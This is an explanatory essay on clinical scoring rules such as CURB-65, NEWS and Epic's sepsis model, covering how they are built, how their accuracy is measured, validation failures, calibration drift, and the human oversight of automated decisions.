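# What the track record of clinical scoring rules shows about oversight of automated decisions

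## What is a clinical scoring rule, and who oversees it?

A clinical scoring rule, or score, is a fixed formula or checklist that turns a few facts about a patient into a risk or a recommended action. Doctors and nurses use scores when they decide whom to admit with pneumonia, which injured ankles to X-ray and which sore throats to treat with antibiotics. Most scores are short enough to work out by hand, and their developers usually publish them in full, so anyone can look up which facts count, how much each one counts and where the cut-offs lie. (Statisticians use "scoring rule" for a way of grading forecasts, which is a different subject.)

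Medicine has used scores for several decades, so their history is one of the longer records we have of people leaving part of a serious judgement to a formula while a person stays responsible for the result. This arrangement is now common with AI systems too.

### How developers build a score

The usual recipe starts with candidate predictors: facts that a clinician can collect quickly and that plausibly bear on the outcome. Researchers record these facts for a large group of patients, wait to see what happens, and fit a regression, a statistical model that finds the set of weights which best reproduces the outcomes. For an outcome such as death, which either happens or doesn't, the model is normally a logistic one:

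log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the patient's probability of dying, each x is 1 if a fact is present and 0 if it is absent, and each b is a weight. Weights such as 1.25 and 1.55 are awkward to add at a bedside, so the developers divide the weights by a common unit and round them to whole points. Then they pick a threshold and specify an action for totals that reach it.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes expert consensus and this conversion of regressions into points as common ways to build a score. It adds that the tools clinicians adopt are nearly always short lists of yes-or-no items with a small maximum total. In the paper's method, which automates the slow part of building a score, language models propose candidate items, and fixed statistical checks accept or reject each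 one against patient data.

CURB-65, a pneumonia score from 2003, illustrates both the method and how developers improvise in practice. Its developers pooled three studies covering 1,068 adults admitted to hospitals in the UK, New Zealand and the Netherlands with pneumonia caught outside hospital. Of these patients, 9% died within 30 days. The developers built the score on about 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest. They began with four warning signs from an existing British rule and looked for what else predicted death after allowing for those four. Being 65 or over multiplied the odds of death by 3.5, and a low level of albumin, a blood protein, multiplied them by 4.7. The regression weights are the natural logarithms of these numbers, 1.25 and 1.55. Dividing both weights by the smaller one and rounding gives one point each.

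The developers then threw albumin out, although it looked like the stronger of the two, because many hospitals could not get the test routinely, least of all at night. Age stayed in. The finished score gives one point for each of the following:

- confusion
- urea above 7 mmol/L (urea is a waste product that the kidneys normally clear from the blood)
- a respiratory rate of 30 breaths a minute or more
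- low blood pressure, meaning a systolic (upper) reading below 90 mm Hg or a diastolic (lower) reading of 60 or less
- age 65 or over

A 72-year-old with pneumonia has a urea of 8 mmol/L, a respiratory rate of 24, a blood pressure of 110/70 and no confusion. The patient gets one point for urea and one for age. The respiratory rate is high but below 30, and the blood pressure is above both limits, so the total is 2. About 9% of the patients with that total died within 30 days, and the developers advise considering treatment under hospital supervision. A patient with 0 or 1 might do well enough at home. A total of 3 or more indicates severe pneumonia and the need for hospital treatment, possibly in intensive care for the highest scores.

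The scoring discards a good deal of information. A respiratory rate of 24 counts the same as a rate of 14, and a urea of 7 instead of 8 would have moved this patient from "consider hospital" to "possibly home". The developers called clinical judgement crucial in every case and expected social circumstances and the patient's wishes to affect where treatment took place.

### Advice and instruction

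Someone has to decide whether a 9% risk of death is high enough to justify a hospital bed, and that decision depends on costs and values that the regression behind the figure doesn't include. In *Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (2006), Reilly and Evans therefore distinguish prediction rules, which give a probability, from decision rules, which recommend a course of action. They want researchers to assess the likely effect on care before turning a prediction rule into a decision rule.

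CURB-65 has gone through that translation more than once. CFPC's *CURB-65 Pneumonia Predictive Tool* (2012), a reference card from the College of Family Physicians of Canada, keeps the original risk estimates but gives firmer advice. For a score of 2, it lists a 30-day death rate of 9.2% and gives the recommended site of care only as "Wards". For a score of 3 or more, it lists "ICU", whereas the developers had suggested intensive care only as a possibility for the highest scores.

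In *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic …*, Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017) collected 27 randomised trials of scores that help with diagnosis. They call a score assistive if it reports a probability or a risk group, and directive if it recommends an action. They also recorded how much freedom each trial left the clinician, and distinguished using a score from following it, since a doctor may have to calculate the score but still be free to ignore what it recommends.

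Of the 27 trials, 25 tested directive scores. Clinicians were expected to use the score in 25 trials, but they had to follow its advice in only seven. They could decline the advice in 19, and the remaining trial tested an assistive system for appendicitis, which gave no advice. Some of the seven were less strict than they sound. In two of them, staff used a rule for limb or ankle injuries to sort patients for X-ray. Patients with a positive result went straight to the X-ray room, and those with a negative result went to a clinician for the ordinary examination.

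Most clinical scores inform a decision that a person makes. Organ allocation, where a published formula ranks the people on a waiting list, is about as close as medicine comes to letting a score determine the outcome.

### What "accurate" means

Calling a score accurate can mean several things, and a score can do well on one measure and badly on another. The table shows 100 invented patients whom a score has sorted into three groups.

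| Group | Patients | Predicted risk of death | Died | Survived | Observed death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 2% | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Middle | 30 | 10% | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| High | 20 | 50% | 6 | 14 | 30% |

Suppose the hospital flags only the high group. **Sensitivity** is the share of deaths that the score flagged (6 of 10, or 60%). **Specificity** is the share of survivors it did not flag (76 of 90, or 84%). **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who died (6 of 20, or 30%). If the hospital lowers the threshold to also flag the middle group, sensitivity rises to 90%, but specificity falls to 54% and positive predictive value to 18%. No threshold improves all three, so choosing one means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each additional death flagged.

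Positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is. If the original threshold were used at a hospital where half as many patients die, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the value would drop from 30% to about 17%. Low values are normal in medicine. The four-item forerunner of CURB-65, with a threshold of two, had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 69% in the patients used to develop CURB-65. Because 9% of patients died, those figures imply that only about one flagged patient in five died. A doctor therefore learns almost nothing about whether the score works from seeing a flagged patient recover.

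**Discrimination** is how well a score ranks patients by risk, whatever the threshold. The standard measure is the **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived in which the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, with ties counting half. In the table, that is 710 of 900 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.79. Random ranking would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

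**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. The invented score is well calibrated in the low and middle groups but poorly calibrated in the high group, where it predicts that 50% of patients will die and 30% do. The AUROC does not reflect this error, because changing the 50% to 30% or 90% would leave the ranking of every pair the same. The difference between 30% and 50% matters a great deal to a family asking about a patient's chances or a hospital deciding how many intensive care beds it needs.

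### The case for rules over unaided judgement

The classic argument for giving experienced doctors a checklist comes from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl, of the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which examined whether an expert's judgment or a formula gives better predictions from a set of facts about a person. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that about 20 studies had compared the two by 1954, and that the formula did as well as the expert or better in every one.

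The earliest of these, from 1928, used a score built much like CURB-65. For each of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors favored success on parole or weighed against it. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

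Burgess did not try to find the best weight for each factor. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that finding the best weights hardly matters. One of his data sets had ten facts about each of 90 psychology graduate students at Illinois. Human judges' predictions of the students' first-year grades correlated 0.33 with the real grades on average (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Regression weights, tested on students whose data had not been used to calculate them, reached 0.57, and equal weights reached 0.60. Random weights, with only the direction of each predictor fixed in advance, beat the average judge in four of Dawes's five data sets and tied in the fifth.

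Regression clearly did best in one comparison, which involved sorting 861 psychiatric patients into neurotic and psychotic. It scored 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights and 0.28 for the clinicians. Sample size probably explains much of that advantage. According to Dawes, regression weights need as many as 15 or 20 cases per predictor to outperform equal weights on new cases. The psychiatric data had 78 cases per predictor, while the Illinois student data had nine.

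The mathematical reason is that totals are not very sensitive to weights. If X and Y are unrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though the weights are reversed. Finer weights would have been hard to justify in CURB-65 anyway, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of age on the odds of death ran from 1.6 to 8.0.

Dawes argued that experts are good at knowing which facts matter to a prediction and whether each one raises or lowers it, but bad at combining them. His best medical example is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival when combined in a regression.

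The largest tally is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), in which Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl had already published a simpler count of the same literature. Of 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 found the two about equal and eight favoured the clinician. A study counted as favouring one side if the gap was at least as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. The eight studies that favoured the clinician had nothing obvious in common. Neither training nor experience made much difference to how well clinicians did.

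That is strong evidence, but for a narrower claim than people sometimes draw from it. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, so the case for the formula is often that it is cheaper and more consistent. The studies also ranged well beyond medicine, to bankruptcies and parole. Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well than weighted formulas. This is consistent with Dawes, who insisted on putting the predictors on a common scale first and called equal weighting without that step nonsensical. CURB-65 avoids the problem by turning every measurement into a yes or a no.

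A larger gap is that these studies compare a formula alone with a person alone. On a ward, the clinician sees the formula's score and makes the final decision, which is a third arrangement with its own record. Grove and Meehl regarded the reply that clinicians can simply use both as dodging the issue, since the score and the clinician's judgment can't both be followed when they disagree about a patient.

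### The broken leg

Meehl himself made the best-known argument for letting doctors override a scoring rule, in the same 1954 book. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives a 0.9 probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible sociologist would disregard the equation.

The equation had no term for broken legs because they are rare and none appeared in the sociologist's data. Even without data, it is clear that a broken leg would keep someone from an evening out. The argument works because the formula makes no allowance for the new fact, and because what we already know makes its effect almost certain.

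CURB-65 leaves out some facts that should change a doctor's decision. A 40-year-old on chemotherapy can arrive with pneumonia and score 0, the total with the lowest death rate (0.7%). But the developers excluded patients with weakened immune systems from their studies, so that figure can't be used to estimate this patient's risk. A doctor who admits the patient is right to override the score, meaning to act against its recommendation.

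It is harder to say how often a doctor should override the score. Every patient has something unusual about them, and a doctor who feels that a 72-year-old "looks well" may only be reweighing facts the score has already counted. The older research gives some reason for caution. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, yet they seldom predicted better than it did. Either decisive exceptions are uncommon, or people find too many of them. In a 1943 study that Grove and Meehl describe, counsellors predicted new college students' grades after interviewing them and reading a thick file on each. An equation that used only an aptitude test and the high school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

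### Two levels of oversight

The broken-leg argument supports one kind of human check, case-level oversight, in which a person looks at a single output before acting on it. The nurse or doctor can catch a mistyped urea result, notice the chemotherapy, ask what the patient wants, and then follow the score or override it.

System-level oversight examines the rule itself. It includes testing a score on new patients, monitoring its performance over the years, auditing its use, and revising or withdrawing it. Researchers, guideline committees, professional colleges, hospital managers and sometimes regulators do this work, and they are rarely at the bedside. For many published scores, no single group is in charge.

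A clinician treating patients one at a time can't easily tell whether a score's risk estimates are accurate. Suppose the true risk for a CURB-65 score of 2 at some hospital were 18.4%, double the 9.2% on the card, and a doctor there treated ten such patients without a death. That would happen 38% of the time if the card were right and 13% of the time if the risk were doubled, so the doctor would have little reason to suspect an error. With pooled records of several hundred patients, a reviewer could find it quickly. Those records wouldn't help a 40-year-old on chemotherapy whose risk the score may understate, because someone has to notice that the same night.

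Even a careful clinician cannot detect some faults at the bedside. The Canadian card gives a point for a systolic pressure of 90 or less, while the original score requires a reading below 90. A doctor who adds up the card correctly will still give a patient with a pressure of 90/70 a point that the developers never intended. To find the error, someone has to compare the card with the 2003 definition.

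## Do scores stay accurate on new patients?

Checking whether a score predicts well for new patients takes far more work than finding the error on the Canadian card, which anyone with the original paper can do in a few minutes. In this check, called external validation, statisticians run the score on patients whose data weren't used to develop it and compare the predictions with what happened. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call such studies "important but often neglected".

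In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 109 articles from 1995 to 2020 that presented new regression-based prediction models, and searched the later literature that cited each one. Only 18 of the articles (17%) had a model that was later externally validated. Allowing for differences in follow-up, the chance of a validation within ten years was 0.16. The chance of an impact study, which compares care with and without the model, was 0.01, a figure based on a single article.

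The survey that went with this search is more worrying, because it found that clinicians were using models that had not been externally validated. Authors replied about 34 of the articles, and for 17 of them they reported that clinicians had used the model, at a median of five sites. Researchers had externally validated only four of those 17 models and had assessed the impact of none. Authors with a model in use may have been more likely to reply, so the true share of models that reach patients is probably lower than half.

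In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), Arshi, Wynants and colleagues estimated from a random sample of 10,660 publications that about 248,000 articles presenting new models had appeared by 2024. Of the 109 articles on regression models that they examined closely, 80% reported discrimination, but only 28% gave any information on calibration. Only 34% printed the final model, and outsiders can hardly test a model without seeing its formula.

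By the same count, about 36,000 external validation articles were published between 1995 and 2020, or roughly one for every four articles that presented a new model. That ratio is higher than 17%, but a few well-known scores are tested repeatedly while most are never tested. For brain injury, *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?* lists 245 external validations of 18 models, and two families of models account for 183 of them.

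New scores are also becoming faster to build. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues used language models to propose checklist items, then tested the resulting checklists on eight prediction tasks from two large databases of hospital records. The checklists did better than those from earlier automatic methods. On two further tasks, which included external validation, they ranked patients better than established guideline scores did. Most new scores receive less testing than this. But such methods speed up only the building. For each new score, someone still has to find patients from elsewhere and learn their outcomes.

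### Why accuracy falls elsewhere

The best-known reason is overfitting, which means fitting the score partly to chance patterns in the developers' data. Suppose a team tests 50 facts that have no bearing on death and keeps every one that passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance. About two or three will pass by chance. These facts are correlated with death in the team's own data, so they make the score look more accurate, but at the next hospital they only add noise. Overfitting also affects facts that do predict death, though less severely. A fact is more likely to be included if chance has exaggerated its effect, so its weight tends to be too large. The score then predicts risks that are too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest.

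Developers can check a score for overfitting by holding back some of their patients and testing the score on them, as the CURB-65 team did with about a fifth of theirs. Arshi and colleagues rightly did not count a random split of this kind as external validation. The held-back patients come from the same hospitals, where the same staff measured the same things and the researchers applied the same definition of the outcome. The test therefore can't detect problems that arise when any of these change.

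One reason a score's accuracy can change at another hospital is that the patients are different. If the outcome is more or less common there, the positive predictive value changes, as the invented example in the last section showed. The AUROC also depends on the mix of patients, because it is easier to rank a group that includes many obviously healthy people. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. With the same model, months and definition of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The full group was easier to rank because about two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department,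 and hardly any of those had sepsis.

Measurement also varies. A score uses what the staff wrote down, which may differ from the patient's actual condition. To run the model, Dutta and colleagues had to match each of its inputs to the nearest equivalent in their own records. Where the record gave no oxygen treatment, they assumed the patient was breathing ordinary air, which is risky unless nurses reliably record oxygen when they give it. A review of models for kidney injury in intensive care, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, reports that AUROCs often dropped by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 at other sites, and suggests differences in laboratory reference ranges, coding standards and clinical routines as reasons.

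Finally, researchers may define the outcome differently. Hospitals have no single agreed test for sepsis, so researchers infer it from records by one of several sets of criteria. Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same predictions for the same patients:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
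| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is about as large as the bigger drops in the kidney review, and it comes entirely from how the researchers defined sepsis. A vendor and a hospital can therefore report quite different figures for the same model even if both calculated correctly.

The size of the drop is hard to predict. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of 45 models for sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery, found independent tests of only 15. In those tests, one model's accuracy fell from 0.892 to 0.782 and another's from 0.78 to 0.60, while a third's barely changed, from 0.738 to 0.730. The brain-injury models ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94 across their validations. Accuracy can also decline at the hospital where a score was developed, as patients and treatments change,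 and no test at launch can rule that out.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

One of the most closely studied failures involves the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary model whose formula the vendor does not fully publish. Epic Systems, which sells the electronic record software many American hospitals use, released it in 2018. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. It was a logistic regression, the type of model behind many hand-calculated scores, with a mathematical penalty to limit overfitting.

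*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. With the alert set at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

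Those counts are enough to work out how often an alert was right. The calculation needs three rates:

- prevalence, the share of hospitalisations with sepsis: 2,552 / 38,455 = 6.6%
- sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases flagged: (2,552 − 1,709) / 2,552 = 843 / 2,552 = 33.0%
- alert rate, the share of hospitalisations flagged: 6,971 / 38,455 = 18.1%

Multiplying prevalence by sensitivity gives the share of all hospitalisations that had both sepsis and an alert. Dividing by the alert rate then gives the positive predictive value:

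0.066 × 0.330 / 0.181 ≈ 0.12

About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients, so an alert provided only a little information.

Even the correct alerts were often unnecessary. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose antibiotics were late.

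Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Overfitting is a less likely explanation, since Epic had built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters.

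A subtler fault was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders can seem to predict sepsis when it is only picking up the doctor's suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of the model on 77,000 adults in hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. HealthITAnalytics reported that the model's accuracy, measured by AUROC, fell to about 53% when the researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Chance would have given 50%. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist on the study, suspected that some of the model's data included clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally.

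Ordinary validation can miss this kind of error. A model that depends on the doctor's orders may rank patients well in the records but be no use on the ward, because the doctor already knows about the problem by the time the model flags it.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Alerts appeared in 4.9% of the visits, and 3.7% of the patients had sepsis at some point in their stay. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, the paper reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Putting 3.7%, 14.7% and 4.9% into the formula used for Michigan gives a positive predictive value of about 11%. Timing explains this difference too, because the 3.7% includes sepsis at any point in the stay, while the reported sensitivity and predictive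 value count only sepsis within six hours of an alert.

The discrepancy comes from the six-hour window. Of the 2,253 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, only 550 developed sepsis within six hours of the alert. The six-hour analysis counts the other 1,703 as false alarms, which lowers the number of sepsis cases from 5,433 to 3,730. Over the whole stay, the same alerts had a positive predictive value of 31.4% and a sensitivity of 41.5%, but these figures include alerts that came too late as successes. In about half of the 2,253 cases, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

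Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that went off at random. Of the patients who didn't trigger the real alert, 97.7% were free of sepsis, compared with 98% of those who didn't trigger the random one. Sepsis is rare enough that this percentage would be high for almost any alert.

### A better second version

Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the average AUROC was 0.65 for the sepsis model and no higher than 0.79 for any tool. Three tools, including the sepsis model, scored below the confidence intervals Epic had reported. Epic replied that the studies mostly covered first-generation models,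 and that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients.

That reply has some merit. The second version, released in 2022, replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up the outputs of a long sequence of small decision trees. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. Each system had first tuned it on its own past patients. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff score that would flag 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

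| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that flags 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new model outperformed the old one at every site. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value at the same sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the new model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

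The table also supports local testing. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but its positive predictive value was lower there than at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Some of the study's choices make these numbers look better. The model's predictions are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded them. This removed 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, though in practice doctors would have had no reliable warning for those patients. The definition of sepsis also required cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may itself prompt a doctor to order.

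Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. The figures in the table treat each patient's stay as one case, but the model issues a new prediction every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint on the second version, reports an AUROC of 0.86 counted by patient and 0.62 counted by prediction. The positive predictive value drops from 14.5% to 4%. The prediction-level figures are closer to what a nurse faces when deciding whether to act on an alert. In the four-system study, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis starting in the next four hours.

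As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the old one. Testing whether sepsis alerts save lives requires trials such as SCREEN, because an AUROC doesn't measure the effect of alerts on deaths.

A score can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly, as Epic's score for opioid risk did. *External Validation of Epic* (2026) covers about 705,000 patients in three health systems, of whom 0.3% had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder within a year. The researchers rated the score's discrimination excellent, with an AUROC of 0.815. But the score flagged only 185 of the 2,362 patients who had one of those outcomes (8%), and 93% of its flags were false.

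### Do simple scores do worse?

This history seems to favor scores that hospitals can read, but testing that preference requires running both readable and opaque scores on the same patients.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores that warn when a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), its revision NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) are published and simple enough to work out by hand. They award points for vital signs such as breathing rate, pulse and blood pressure. The other three are the proprietary Epic Deterioration Index, Rothman Index and eCART, a machine-learning model. The study used data from 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. In 16,693 of those stays, the patient died on the ward or moved from it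 to intensive care.

The table gives each score's AUROC for deterioration within 24 hours. The last two columns show results at a moderate-risk threshold, which the researchers chose to match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5 as closely as they could.

| Score | Formula | AUROC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Proprietary | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS2 | Published | 0.831 | 107,208 | 13,719 |
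| NEWS | Published | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| MEWS | Published | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand, did slightly better than Epic's index, with a higher AUROC at all seven hospitals. But eCART was clearly better than both. It caught nearly as many deteriorations as NEWS while raising an alert in 41,540 fewer stays, which would save a lot of nursing time. Edelson and colleagues credit its use of trends and its method, which works well with missing values and with facts that matter in combination. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, and none of the other five scores includes either.

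Two of the researchers hold patents on eCART, and one of them also owns part of AgileMD, the company behind it. The team calculated eCART and the simple scores from stored records, whereas the Epic and Rothman scores had run live, where staff could see and act on them. These are reasons to want an independent repeat before relying on the exact size of eCART's lead.

NEWS's small lead over Epic's index is less certain. Edelson and colleagues cite three earlier studies at other academic centres, and Epic's index appeared to do better than NEWS in two of them. One of the three counted calls to the hospital's emergency team as deterioration, which could favour Epic's index if staff made those calls after seeing a high score. The index's AUROC also ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 across the seven Yale hospitals, a much larger difference than the 0.02 between it and NEWS overall. For some hospitals, accuracy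 may depend more on where a score is used than on which of these two they choose.

The evidence on sepsis is also mixed. TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* describes a comparison of Epic's model with three simple sets of criteria, SIRS, SOFA and qSOFA. Epic's model was more accurate at high thresholds, but its warnings came later and it missed more cases. The second version looks stronger. Wong and colleagues judged in 2026 that it outperforms the simple criteria, though they based this on results from other studies and did not run the criteria on their own patients.

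### What a readable formula reveals about accuracy

A hospital can infer very little about a score's accuracy from whether it is readable. At Yale, the published scores ranged from 0.757 to 0.831 and the proprietary ones from 0.808 to 0.895, so the two groups overlap. The most accurate score could not be calculated by hand, although the least accurate could. Dawes's results with equal weights suggest why simple scores are often nearly as accurate as complicated ones, but eCART shows that a complicated model can still be more accurate when it uses information the simple scores leave out.

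Publishing a formula makes accuracy easier to check. Edelson and colleagues could calculate NEWS for every patient from stored vital signs, and a hospital that had never used NEWS could do the same. For Epic's index, they relied on scores that Epic's software had already produced. Even a simple score can't be checked this way if its formula is unpublished, and two-thirds of the articles in Arshi's sample never printed their final model.

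Checking a scoring rule takes more than reading its formula. One of the checklists that Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues generated predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. It gives one point if a measure of lung function is at or below 50% of the expected value, another if it is at or below 30%, and further points for a steep decline or long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. A reader can see that everyone at or below 30% is automatically high-risk, and a careful reader will also notice that the paper calls the checklist a one-year mortality score in one place and a three-year score in another. But finding out how many of those patients die within one year, or three, requires following them and counting the deaths.

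## Why do accurate scores become wrong over time?

A score can lose accuracy while its formula stays the same, so comparing its predictions with actual deaths once isn't enough. The predicted risks go out of date as surgery gets safer, patients get older, and hospitals record more data. Statisticians call this calibration drift. It can leave the ranking of patients almost unchanged, so a hospital that monitors only the AUROC, which measures ranking, may miss it for years.

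### Measuring the error

The simplest measure is the **observed-to-expected ratio**, or O:E:

O:E = number of patients who died / sum of all patients' predicted risks

If the predicted risks of 1,000 patients add up to 50 deaths and 40 patients die, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means the score predicted too many deaths.

Two further measures come from fitting a small regression to what actually happened. Let L be the log-odds of the predicted risk p, which is log(p / (1 − p)), and let q be the risk that the outcomes support. The regression is:

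log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × L

**Calibration-in-the-large** is the estimated value of a with b fixed at 1. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the predictions are too high overall. The **calibration slope** is the estimated value of b, and 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, as they are after overfitting.

Suppose better surgery cuts every patient's odds of dying to a third. A predicted risk of 50% should now be 25%, and a predicted 5% should be 1.7%. The score now greatly overstates every patient's risk, and calibration-in-the-large falls to log(1/3), or −1.10. But it still ranks patients in the same order, the calibration slope is still 1, and the AUROC hardly changes.

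### EuroSCORE

Something similar happened to EuroSCORE, the European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. It is based on 19,030 operations from autumn 1995. A version with whole-number points appeared in 1999, and a "logistic" version, which uses the regression weights directly, followed in 2003.

British heart surgeons send their results to a national register, so researchers could compare the logistic version's predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations from April 2001 to March 2011. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites the case as an example of drift.

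| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| O:E | 0.76 | 0.37 |

The rounded percentages give 0.73 for the first ratio, slightly below the published figure. By the end, the score predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, which most researchers would call good.

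A rough correction needs only the two averages from the end of the period. The difference between their log-odds is:

log(0.028 / 0.972) − log(0.076 / 0.924) ≈ −3.55 + 2.50 = −1.05

A predicted risk of 10% has log-odds of −2.20. Subtracting 1.05 gives −3.25, which converts back to a risk of about 3.7%.

This shortcut is about right but tends to correct too little. The same shift takes nearly two-thirds off a 5% risk but only about half off a 50% risk, so the average doesn't come down far enough. Su, Jaki and colleagues fitted the correction properly for British heart bypass patients in *A review of statistical updating methods for clinical prediction models*. For patients from 2007 to 2010, the score predicted 6.16% mortality and 2.67% died. The shortcut would give a correction of −0.87 for that group, but the fitted value was −0.99. The fitted value for patients from the next two years was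 −1.06.

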